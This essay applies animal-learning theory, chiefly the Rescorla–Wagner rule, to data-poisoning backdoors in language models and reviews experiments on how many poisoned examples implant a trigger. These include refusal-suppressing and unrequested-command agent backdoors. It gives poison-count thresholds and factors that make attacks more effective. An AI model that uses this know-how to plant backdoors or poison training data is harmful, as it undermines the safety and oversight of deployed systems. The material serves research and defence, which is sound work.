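# What animal learning theory predicts about few-exposure backdoors in neural networks

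## Backdoors and classical conditioning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network learns from a few altered training examples and shows only when a particular feature appears in its input. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Psychologists have studied a similar kind of learning in animals, classical conditioning, for more than a century. For example, a dog that repeatedly hears a tone just before food arrives comes to salivate at the tone alone. In both cases, the learner encounters two events together a limited number of times, and afterwards the first alone produces a response. Psychologists have mathematical theories of how many pairings an animal needs and what prevents it from learning them, and the same two questions arise about backdoors.

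Suppose a sailing club trains a small language model to write weather reports, and a prankster slips 200 extra documents into the training data. In each, the request mentions a lighthouse and the report rhymes. The trained model writes plain prose unless a request mentions a lighthouse, in which case it rhymes. The word "lighthouse" is the trigger and the rhyming is the payload. The 200 documents are the poisoned examples, and the rest of the training data is clean.

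The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, here 200. The poison share is the fraction of all the training data that is poisoned. If the club has a million documents, the share is 0.02%. If it has ten million, the count is still 200 but the share drops to 0.002%. Researchers often calculate the share in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, so it also depends on how long the poisoned documents are. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a backdoor forms depends on the count and hardly at all on the share.

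The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. If the club sends 100 requests that mention a lighthouse and 93 of the reports rhyme, the rate is 93%. The rate isn't enough by itself, because a model that always rhymed would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often their models behaved normally without the trigger, and how often they did so when the input contained something similar to it, such as "lightship" in the club's case. An attacker wants normal behavior without the trigger as well as a high success rate, because the backdoor can then pass ordinary testing, where testers have no reason to type the trigger.

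### Cues, outcomes and the acquisition curve

For the dog, the tone is the cue, or conditioned stimulus, and the food is the outcome, or unconditioned stimulus. Each presentation of the tone followed by food is one trial. Plotting the strength of the dog's response to the tone against the number of trials gives an acquisition curve, which rises and then levels off. In most animal data the rise is slow at first and then steepens, which gives the curve a stretched S shape.

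*An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the principle that learning depends on how well a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. An animal learns both when the two occur together and when they don't. This principle replaced the view that the cue and the outcome only have to come close together in time, which experiments in the 1960s made hard to hold. In an effect called blocking, for example, a rat that already expects a shock after a light learns very little about a tone that the experimenter adds to the light.

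### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this principle into an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, meaning how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α is the salience of the cue, which is higher for a loud tone than for a faint one. β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. α and β both lie between 0 and 1. λ is the maximum associative strength that the outcome can support, and it is zero on a trial without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error, which is the outcome that occurred minus the outcome that the cues together predicted. Only the strengths of cues present on the trial change.

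For example, suppose a dog hears a tone for the first time and then gets food. The tone has α = 0.5, and the food has β = 0.6 and λ = 1. Because αβ = 0.3, each trial increases the tone's associative strength by 30% of the remaining error.

| Trial | V before | Prediction error | ΔV | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

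Each gain is smaller than the one before because the tone already predicts more of the food. Such a rule is usually called an error-correction rule because, over many trials, learning reduces the error that drives it (Gluck, 2007).

*The geometry of learning* (Calcagni, 2016) gives a general formula for the single-cue values in the table, in which the strength after n trials is λ[1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ]. With αβ at 0.3, the tone passes 90% of its maximum strength on the seventh trial. With αβ at 0.01, the default learning rate that Hoppe and colleagues suggest for simulations, it takes 230 trials. That number is close to some of the poison counts in the backdoor literature, but only by coincidence, because 0.01 is a modelling convention that was not derived from a language model. The rule gives the shape of the learning curve, but the number of trials depends on αβ, which has to be measured.

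The main novelty of the Rescorla–Wagner rule was the sum inside the bracket, which makes all the cues present share one error. The earlier equations of Hull and of Bush and Mosteller compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time, as Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) point out in *PALMS*, a paper on software that simulates conditioning models. Suppose that on a fourth trial the experimenter adds a light, new to the dog and as salient as the tone. The tone's strength is already 0.657, so the error is 0.343, and tone and light each gain about 0.103. If the light alone had been paired with the food, it would have gained 0.3.

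The rule predicts the largest gain on the first trial, while animals usually start slowly. Barto and Sutton (1981), in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, a technical report on learning machines, list this among the theory's best-established shortcomings. The mismatch could arise because V is a hidden quantity and the visible response need not rise in step with it, but that explanation requires a further assumption about how V turns into behaviour, which the 1972 equation does not supply.

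### The same rule in engineering

Barto and Sutton also noticed something that, they wrote, few people had realised. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published a method for training a simple artificial neuron, now usually called the delta rule. The neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. A teacher supplies the correct answer z, and every weight then changes by

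Δwᵢ = c(z − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ

where c is a small positive constant. Let each input stand for a cue, with xᵢ = 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Let z equal λ when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. Write V for w and αβ for c. For a cue that is present, the formula becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule; for a cue that is absent, the xᵢ at the end makes the change zero, as Rescorla and Wagner require. Barto and Sutton call the two "essentially identical" and find the match striking, because Widrow and Hoff wanted a way to solve sets of linear equations and had no interest in animals.

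The delta rule is in turn a case of gradient descent, the general method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent measures the error with a formula, finds how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces it. If the measure is half the squared error, E = ½(z − Σwⱼxⱼ)², its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(z − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ. A step of size c against that slope is exactly Widrow and Hoff's weight change. Where cues differ in salience, each weight has its own step size and the argument is otherwise the same. Barto and Sutton note that if the steps shrink suitably over time, the weights settle on the values with the least total squared error, which are the values linear regression gives.

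An equation that psychologists fitted to rats and dogs is thus a simple member of the family of methods used to train language models. In a large network, its error term still applies at the output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual training loss pushes each probability by an amount proportional to the target (1 for the token that came next, 0 for all the others) minus the probability the model assigned. Hoppe and colleagues describe backpropagation, the procedure that carries this error back through the layers, as a generalised delta rule.

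The linear Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue one weight for each outcome, and that weight doesn't change when the cue is absent. In a network with many layers, the trigger affects the output through weights it shares with thousands of other features, so training on something else can change what the trigger does. A result that follows strictly from the Rescorla–Wagner equation is therefore only a hypothesis about a language model that needs its own test.

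### Matching the parts

| In conditioning | In backdoor training | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue (the tone) | Trigger | Good: each is an input that can come to predict something |
| Outcome (the food) | Payload, as the target text in a poisoned example | Doubtful: food matters to the animal before any training |
| Trial | Poisoned example | Doubtful: one weight update can cover many examples |
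| Prediction error | Target minus predicted probability | Good at the output, indirect in the deeper layers |
| Associative strength V | No single quantity; attack success rate is the nearest measure | Doubtful: the rate measures behaviour, and V is hidden |
| The conditioning chamber | The rest of the poisoned document | Fair: both are cues that are present along with the main one |
| Time between trials | Clean data between poisoned examples | Very doubtful: a clean document is also a learning trial |

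The payload acts as the outcome during training, when the network receives it as the correct answer, and as the response afterwards, when the network has to produce it. For a dog, the outcome and the response are separate, since the food arrives from outside and the dog salivates. The payload also has none of the intensity or importance that food has for a hungry dog or shock has for a rat. Rhyme is no more important to the club's model than plain prose, and every token in every document produces some error. Several arguments from animal learning depend on how intense or important the outcome is, and these carry over poorly to networks.

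Trials are hard to count in neural networks because networks train on batches of examples and adjust their weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the models needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest, but did not test, that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If they are right, a trial corresponds to an update that includes some poisoned data, and ten poisoned documents in one batch are closer to one strong trial than to ten trials.

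Clean data are the hardest part of backdoor training to match to something in conditioning. Between trials, a dog waits in the chamber while its body and brain carry on. A network's weights don't change between updates, so only training on other data can stand in for the passage of time, and that training changes the weights too. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a clean document without the trigger should leave the trigger's strength unchanged, just as a tone keeps its strength through an hour of silence. The document can still change the strength of the surrounding context, which corresponds to the chamber, because a weather request answered in plain prose is a trial with the context present but no rhyme.

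Experimenters sometimes build in that second role on purpose. In their fine-tuning experiments (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The clean examples were of the same sort but had no trigger, and their target was normal behaviour. This design resembles discrimination training, in which an animal gets food when a tone sounds in the chamber but no food when there is no tone. Under the rule, this training weakens the chamber's association with food and strengthens the tone's. The clean examples therefore correspond to the trials without the tone, not to the time between trials.

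There is also evidence that training on trigger-free data weakens a backdoor. The same researchers took models with working backdoors and continued to train them on clean data only, for at least 1,700 more updates, and the attack success rate slowly fell. The linear rule does not predict this, because it leaves the strength of an absent cue unchanged, but the decline is unsurprising in a network where the trigger shares weights with other inputs.

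### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a pattern without training. If a user's prompt contains three requests about lighthouses, each with a rhyming report, the club's model may well rhyme its answer to a fourth, even if no prankster ever touched its data. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Nested Learning* (2025) defines broadly as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from the context it receives. In-context learning does not change the weights, so the pattern is gone in a new conversation, whereas a backdoor from poisoned data remains in every conversation because repeated updates built it into the weights.

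*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens the slow route to the gradual build-up of knowledge in the brain's cortex and the fast route to the hippocampus, which records single episodes quickly. This comparison can lead readers to mistake a finding about prompts for a finding about training, though it is attractive to anyone who wants to explain how an animal can learn from one trial.

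What a model can do with the same facts depends on whether it gets them in the prompt or through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two routes in controlled tests of what models could infer from new information. Fine-tuning could generalise surprisingly narrowly, and the prompt did better in some cases. Adding inferences that a model had drawn in context to the fine-tuning data improved the results. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites earlier work that found a stark difference between the routes on tasks that depend on the overall structure of a set of relations.

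*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the value of both context and weights by how many bits each saves the model on later questions. It proves that in both cases this value equals the information stored about the question, plus a general correction to the model's starting guesses, minus whatever the model loses in reading the memory out. But this measure doesn't show how many exposures a memory took to form, so an experiment that counts examples in a prompt is at best weak evidence of how many poisoned training examples a backdoor needs.

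### Rival theories and what they disagree about

Research on animal conditioning is useful here because it has produced several theories that fit many of the same experiments but disagree about how many exposures learning takes and what prevents it, the two things that matter for backdoors. If the Rescorla–Wagner rule were the only theory, there would be little reason to bring in animals, because one could study gradient descent directly.

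Pearce and Hall (1980), reviewing failures to learn, distinguished theories in which the outcome loses its effectiveness from theories in which the cue does. The Rescorla–Wagner rule (1972) is of the first kind. When other cues already predict the food, there is no prediction error, so the food produces no learning, while the cue's salience stays fixed. In theories of the second kind, the cue's associability, meaning how readily it enters into new learning, rises or falls with experience. These theories can therefore explain latent inhibition, the slow learning about a cue that an animal has previously met without consequence. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain it, because a neutral cue followed by nothing produces no error and so no change.

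Theories in which attention to a cue changes with experience also disagree with each other. In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, an animal attends most to the cues that have best predicted outcomes, so it learns new associations with those cues faster. In Pearce and Hall's theory, it attends most to cues whose consequences are still uncertain, and learns faster about those instead. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support each side. In the sailing club example, Mackintosh's theory predicts that "lighthouse" is an easier trigger if the word already reliably predicted something in the clean data, while Pearce and Hall's predicts that it is easier if what followed the word had been erratic.

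The number of exposures needed also depends on whether a cue's associability can change. In a later version of Pearce and Hall's theory, a cue's new associability is a weighted average of its old value and the size of the latest surprise. With equal weights, a cue at 0.1 rises to 0.55 after one completely unexpected outcome, and the next trial can teach several times as much as it would have at the old value. For a learner with fixed salience, the value stays at 0.1. Two networks that behaved like these two learners would need very different numbers of poisoned examples to learn the same backdoor.

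Networks are in one respect better subjects for this argument than animals, because an experimenter can choose every document a network is trained on and then repeat the training with one thing changed. Nobody has a full record of what a rat experienced before it reached the laboratory. Souly and colleagues did something close to this in their main experiment, training 72 models from scratch while varying model size, the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each combination.

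## Poisoning experiments that separate count from share

An experiment that fixes the share of poisoned documents cannot show whether a backdoor's formation depends on that share or on the number of poisoned documents. If an experimenter poisons 0.1% of the documents, a dataset of one million contains 1,000 poisoned documents, and a dataset of ten million contains 10,000. If the backdoor forms in models trained on each dataset, 0.1% may be a large enough share, or 1,000 may be a large enough count. To find out which, the experimenter has to keep the count the same while adding clean data.

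Earlier researchers mostly didn't separate the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. In a 2024 study of poisoned pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text), Yiming Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. If the share mattered rather than the count, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more documents. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues later used, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents, but 250 were enough to implant a backdoor. Experiments at a 0.1% share would therefore not have come near the point where the backdoor fails.

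### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the data.

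The researchers took their payload, gibberish text, from Zhang and colleagues. It can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse them. Instead of an attack success rate, they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

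With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor formed at every model size and every corpus size, and perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not form. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor formed in both models, even though the share was about 22 times smaller for the largest.

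The timing of the backdoors during training also suggests that the count of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so models of every size had seen about half of them by the halfway point. By then, a 13-billion-parameter model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as a 600-million-parameter one, yet their backdoors began to work at about the same stage of training. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of all the runs overlapped.

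The weakness of this design is that model size and corpus size mostly grow together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a larger corpus may dilute the poison while the larger model makes up for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and partly test it with runs on half and double the usual data, which keep the model fixed while the corpus grows, but only fourfold. Experiments on a single model are better evidence here.

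### One model, many mixtures

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway checkpoint, with a new payload that switched the model's output from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and the share of poisoned examples in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%). In one comparison, the overall poison share ran from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates across that fiftyfold range.

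The exception is that models needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion of them. At a given proportion, it did not matter whether poisoned batches were consecutive or separated by four clean batches.

In another Pythia experiment, the researchers tested the highest possible density by training on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. They started from three checkpoints, taken about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end. All three models had a high attack success rate after four batches. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so the models saw about 4,100 poisoned examples in only four weight updates. The language switch clearly didn't require 4,100 separate updates, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a model needs successive updates on poisoned data. They expect this to matter little for realistic attacks,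 in which few poisoned documents would land in the same batch.

The three checkpoints also differed fourfold in how much clean text the model had been trained on before any poison was introduced, with no visible effect. The researchers first compared the checkpoints at one low learning rate (the step size of each update). When they repeated the comparison with Pythia's original learning rates, the results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint but otherwise similar.

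### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could vary the amount of clean data more widely. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poisoned examples shuffled in. Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in data barely changed it. The models also kept refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

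The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. When the payload was a switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Fifty examples are 5% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000.

The learning rate had a far larger effect than the amount of clean data. On datasets of 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. So any threshold for the number of poisoned examples depends on the training setup.

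The order of the data can matter too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples were too few, though 100 worked. The amount of clean data also mattered in this arrangement. Models first trained on 1,000 examples needed less poison than models first trained on 10,000. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this. The result is hard to reconcile with the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean training made no difference, and it means the main finding is safest when limited to poison mixed evenly through the data.

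To summarise the fine-tuning results, the researchers used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit a set of numbers. Write S for the attack success rate, n for the size of the dataset and k for the poison count. For Llama, the program found

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Dataset size has only a weak effect in this formula, because the exponent on n shrinks towards zero as k grows. Reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The count needed grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The formula for Pythia did not contain n. But the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The fit is therefore a fair description of the range they tested but a poor basis for predictions far outside it.

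In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found much the same thing with another payload. They trained models to answer triggered requests with a single word of agreement, using 5 to 250 poisoned examples, datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The agreement rate approached 100% once the number of poisoned examples passed about 50, largely regardless of dataset or model size.

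### A count near a thousand

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how a more elaborate behaviour forms in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to software tools. The payload was one extra command that the user had not requested. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, independently varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if its attack success rate reached 90%.

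No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data. At the smallest clean set, 750 poisoned examples are 49% of the total, so even a model whose training data were nearly half poison could fail to learn the behaviour. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Sorting the same runs by poison share gives a less orderly picture:

| Poison share | Runs | Successful runs |
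|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 18 | 0 |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Over 65% | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude from the dip in the middle of the table that the share has no steady relation to success. That seems too strong, since the success rate rises overall from the top of the table to the bottom. However, runs with a high share also tended to have a high count, so some rise would appear even if only the count mattered. The floor at 750 is better evidence because it held at every level of clean data. It is still imperfect, because every run went through its data twice, so runs with more clean data also had more updates.

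Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses, which measure the error on the training data, were almost identical, so the loss could not be used to tell the two failures from the two successes. Because of this variation, the researchers do not estimate a probability of success for each combination of poisoned and clean examples. If two runs out of four succeed, the true probability could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

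The balance of poisoned and clean examples also affected how often models produced the payload without the trigger. Among successful runs with no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 of 36 models produced it on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. Where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and the rest often produced the payload without the trigger. Among successful runs with 795 clean examples, the median model produced it on 94% of untriggered prompts, compared with 0.5% when there were 1,988.

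The number of poisoned examples determined whether these models learned the payload, while the clean examples taught them to withhold it when the trigger was absent. A payload that appears without its trigger is not really a backdoor, so the count alone did not determine whether the models ended up with one. Souly and colleagues could not have seen this, because their fine-tuning datasets always had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

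### Constant within a task

The thresholds so far range from about 50 to about 1,000 poisoned examples, but others are lower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, with the wrong label as the payload. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. The study raised the poison count from 15 to 24 in unusually fine steps of one example, with three seeds at each count. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attack success was under 2% with 10 poisoned examples. It averaged 31% with 15, 56% with 19 and 94% with 24, with a dip at 22, where results varied widely between seeds. Attack success rose steeply over this range, but not all at once at a single count.

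Lelle's experiment cannot separate count from share because the clean data stayed at 546 examples. It does show how easily a threshold shifts when other conditions change. With 5 poisoned examples, the attack had a 58% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0% on the smaller model. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the capacity of the added weights cut the smaller model's success rate from 100% to 53%, and using a different trigger brought it to 79%.

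| Study | Payload | Training | Poisoned examples needed | Data sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | A wrong label | Fine-tuning, 1.5B parameters | 15 to 25 | 546 clean examples |
| Tan and colleagues | One word of agreement | Fine-tuning, 1B to 8B | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | A switch to German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
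| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining, 600M to 13B | Between 100 and 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | An unrequested command | Fine-tuning, 4B | 750 to about 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

"Constant" therefore means constant within a task. If the model, payload, trigger and training recipe stay the same, adding clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed. Changing any of those can change the number a lot, so 250 is not a general threshold.

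The counts in the table are also not quite comparable, because the studies repeated their data a different number of times. Souly and colleagues went through their fine-tuning data once and Pallakonda and colleagues twice. Lelle's settings allowed up to 200 updates of 16 examples each, enough to go through the data five or six times. On those settings, 20 poisoned examples would amount to about 110 exposures, which is closer to the other fine-tuning results than the table suggests. The studies also defined success differently. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% from 90 poisoned examples, which would count as a success by any of these definitions, but fewer examples might have been enough.

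Even within one task, the number of poisoned examples doesn't by itself determine how well an attack works. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the poison count fixed and changed only which poisoned examples they used. Across three backdoors, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experimenters choose poisoned examples at random, so published thresholds apply to typical examples, and a well-chosen set could achieve higher attack success at the same count.

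How easily a model learns a backdoor depends on what the backdoor does. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, a backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked 100% or nearly 100% of the time in models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the model most susceptible to a backdoor that suppressed refusals.

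### Larger corpora and harder behaviours

The largest corpus in these pretraining experiments had 260 billion tokens, while leading commercial models train on trillions. Whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale depends on how fast the threshold grows with corpus size, and three poison counts are too few to measure this. The threshold for gibberish lay between 100 and 250 documents at every corpus size, and it could have risen within that range undetected.

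Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed grows as the corpus size raised to some power p, where p is 0 if the count is constant and 1 if the share is constant. The steepest growth that fits the results is from just over 100 documents at 6 billion tokens to just under 250 at 260 billion, which gives a p of about 0.24. The similar training curves suggest that the real figure is lower. At 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 600 documents with a p of 0.24 and about 9,600 with a constant share. So even the steepest growth that fits the results is much closer to a constant count than to a constant share, although this extrapolates to a corpus nearly 40 times larger than the largest one tested.

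*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the damage poisoning does to a model's predictions of ordinary clean text, but did not measure backdoors. It found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poison share, with an exponent that changes with model size and training time. The poisoned and clean models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the poison count rose along with the share, and this scaling law can't separate their effects.

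The other large gap is whether complex behaviours need more examples, which Souly and colleagues leave open. Gibberish, German, a one-word answer and a fixed command are all simple payloads. Two results hint that harder payloads do need more. The unrequested command took more examples than anything else in the table. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for an agent's action after further clean training, and 250 documents produced no successes in five pretraining runs. But these studies also differed in their models, training methods and standards of success. None of them ran a direct test, which would train the same model in the same way on increasingly complex payloads and find the threshold for each.

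## Why an error-correcting learner counts exposures

If the clean data never contain the trigger, the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the pattern that Souly and colleagues found, in which the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the training data. Changing one assumption in the short derivation shows where this pattern should break down.

### Deriving the constant count

Suppose that none of the sailing club's clean documents mentions a lighthouse, and that the word shares no features with the words they do contain. Clean documents then leave the trigger's associative strength V exactly where it was. Each poisoned document closes a fraction k = αβ of the gap between V and λ, so after n of them

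V = λ[1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

The formula has no term for clean documents, so V is the same whether ten or ten million of them separate one poisoned document from the next. We can call this explanation of the constant count non-interference.

With λ = 1 and k = 0.01, V is 0.63 after 100 poisoned documents and 0.92 after 250. Here k is again illustrative, not fitted. With k = 0.001, V would take about 2,500 documents to reach 0.92. The equation could therefore explain why the count stays constant, but not why it is 250.

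In the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to Llama's fine-tuning, the logarithm of the attack success rate, measured from a ceiling of 86%, shrinks by 14% with each additional poisoned example, just as the gap in V shrinks by a fraction k. The amount of clean data affects only the logarithm's starting size. But many other formulas would also fit, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

The learning rate provides a firmer test of the equation. In gradient descent, k is proportional to the learning rate, so for small k, a rate 16 times higher should cut the number of exposures needed by a factor of about 16. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, such an increase did reduce the number, but only by a factor of 4.5.

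It also describes V, while experimenters measure behaviour. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the payload starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each poisoned example raises its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.1 times the remaining error, which is one minus the current probability. The probability reaches 10% after about 48 examples, 50% after about 79 and 90% after about 181. The curve now starts slowly and then steepens, even though clean data still don't affect it.

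An S-shaped curve partly explains why backdoors often seem to appear at a threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues concluded from their 161 runs that the poison count determines whether a backdoor forms but not how strong it is once formed. A steep curve that flattens near 100% would produce that pattern, but it would not explain why runs that differed only in their random seed had such different results.

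Clean documents still matter because they affect the context's strength, as in discrimination training. If the club trained the model on poisoned documents alone, and the trigger and the context (the ordinary features of a request) were equally salient, each would end up with half of the total strength, and the model would partly rhyme in response to any request. When clean requests are plentiful, the context's strength stays near zero and the trigger's strength follows the formula above. This fits Pallakonda and colleagues' finding that clean examples taught their models not to produce the payload without the trigger.

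### Where the count stops being constant

Suppose instead that each clean update shrinks V by a tiny fraction ε, as could happen in a network with shared weights, and that m clean updates lie between one poisoned update and the next. V now rises by k(1 − V) at each poisoned update and decays in between. It stops rising when the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

V = k / [1 − (1 − k)(1 − ε)ᵐ]

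or roughly k/(k + mε). With k = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the results are as follows.

| Clean updates between poisoned ones | Level at which V stops rising | Poisoned updates needed for V = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 161 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 192 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 264 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | Never reaches it |

Up to 1,000 clean updates per poisoned one, dilution raises the count needed by only 19%. Beyond about 2,500, no number of poisoned updates at that spacing brings V to 0.8. The count looks constant over a wide range and then becomes infinite, so a researcher who tested only the flat part would see little sign of what was coming. (Mice depart from this model in the opposite direction, since they learn more from each trial when the trials are further apart.)

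Common training methods include some shrinkage of this kind through weight decay, which multiplies each weight by slightly less than one at every update. With a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the shrinkage is 10⁻⁶ per update. For weight decay in plain gradient descent, k and ε are both proportional to the learning rate, so changing the rate leaves their ratio, and therefore the breakdown point, unchanged.

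If every run in the pretraining experiments used batches of about 2 million tokens, as Pythia does, 250 evenly spaced poisoned documents would arrive about once every 11 updates in the smallest corpus and once every 500 in the largest. With the invented constants above, V would end at 0.92 in the smallest and 0.88 in the largest, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would miss. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the documents would arrive once every 19,000 updates and V would end at 0.35. Different constants would change the corpus size at which the backdoor fails, but the example shows that results as flat as those of Souly and colleagues are compatible with failure at commercial scale.

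Language models do learn facts in small gains that fade. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the training batches of partly trained OLMo models. They showed some passages once and others ten times, 100 updates apart, and tracked the probability the models assigned to the facts. The probability rose immediately after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. The first exposure produced the largest gain, as an error-correction rule predicts.

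Chang and colleagues found that the gain from seeing a fact faded linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it fell as much between updates 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. The table instead assumes that V shrinks by a constant fraction, and so loses the same proportion in every thousand updates. Extending Chang and colleagues' line gives the point at which the gain is gone. They infer that if a fact's appearances are further apart than this interval, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Souly and colleagues saw the attack success rate of a Pythia backdoor also fall roughly logarithmically during clean pretraining, which suggests that backdoors fade in a similar way.

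*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge to the constant count. It trained models with 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into both corpora and repeated up to 256 times. On nearly all tests, the model trained on the larger corpus had memorised less at the same number of repetitions. The insertions' share of the training data therefore mattered, at counts similar to those in the poisoning experiments.

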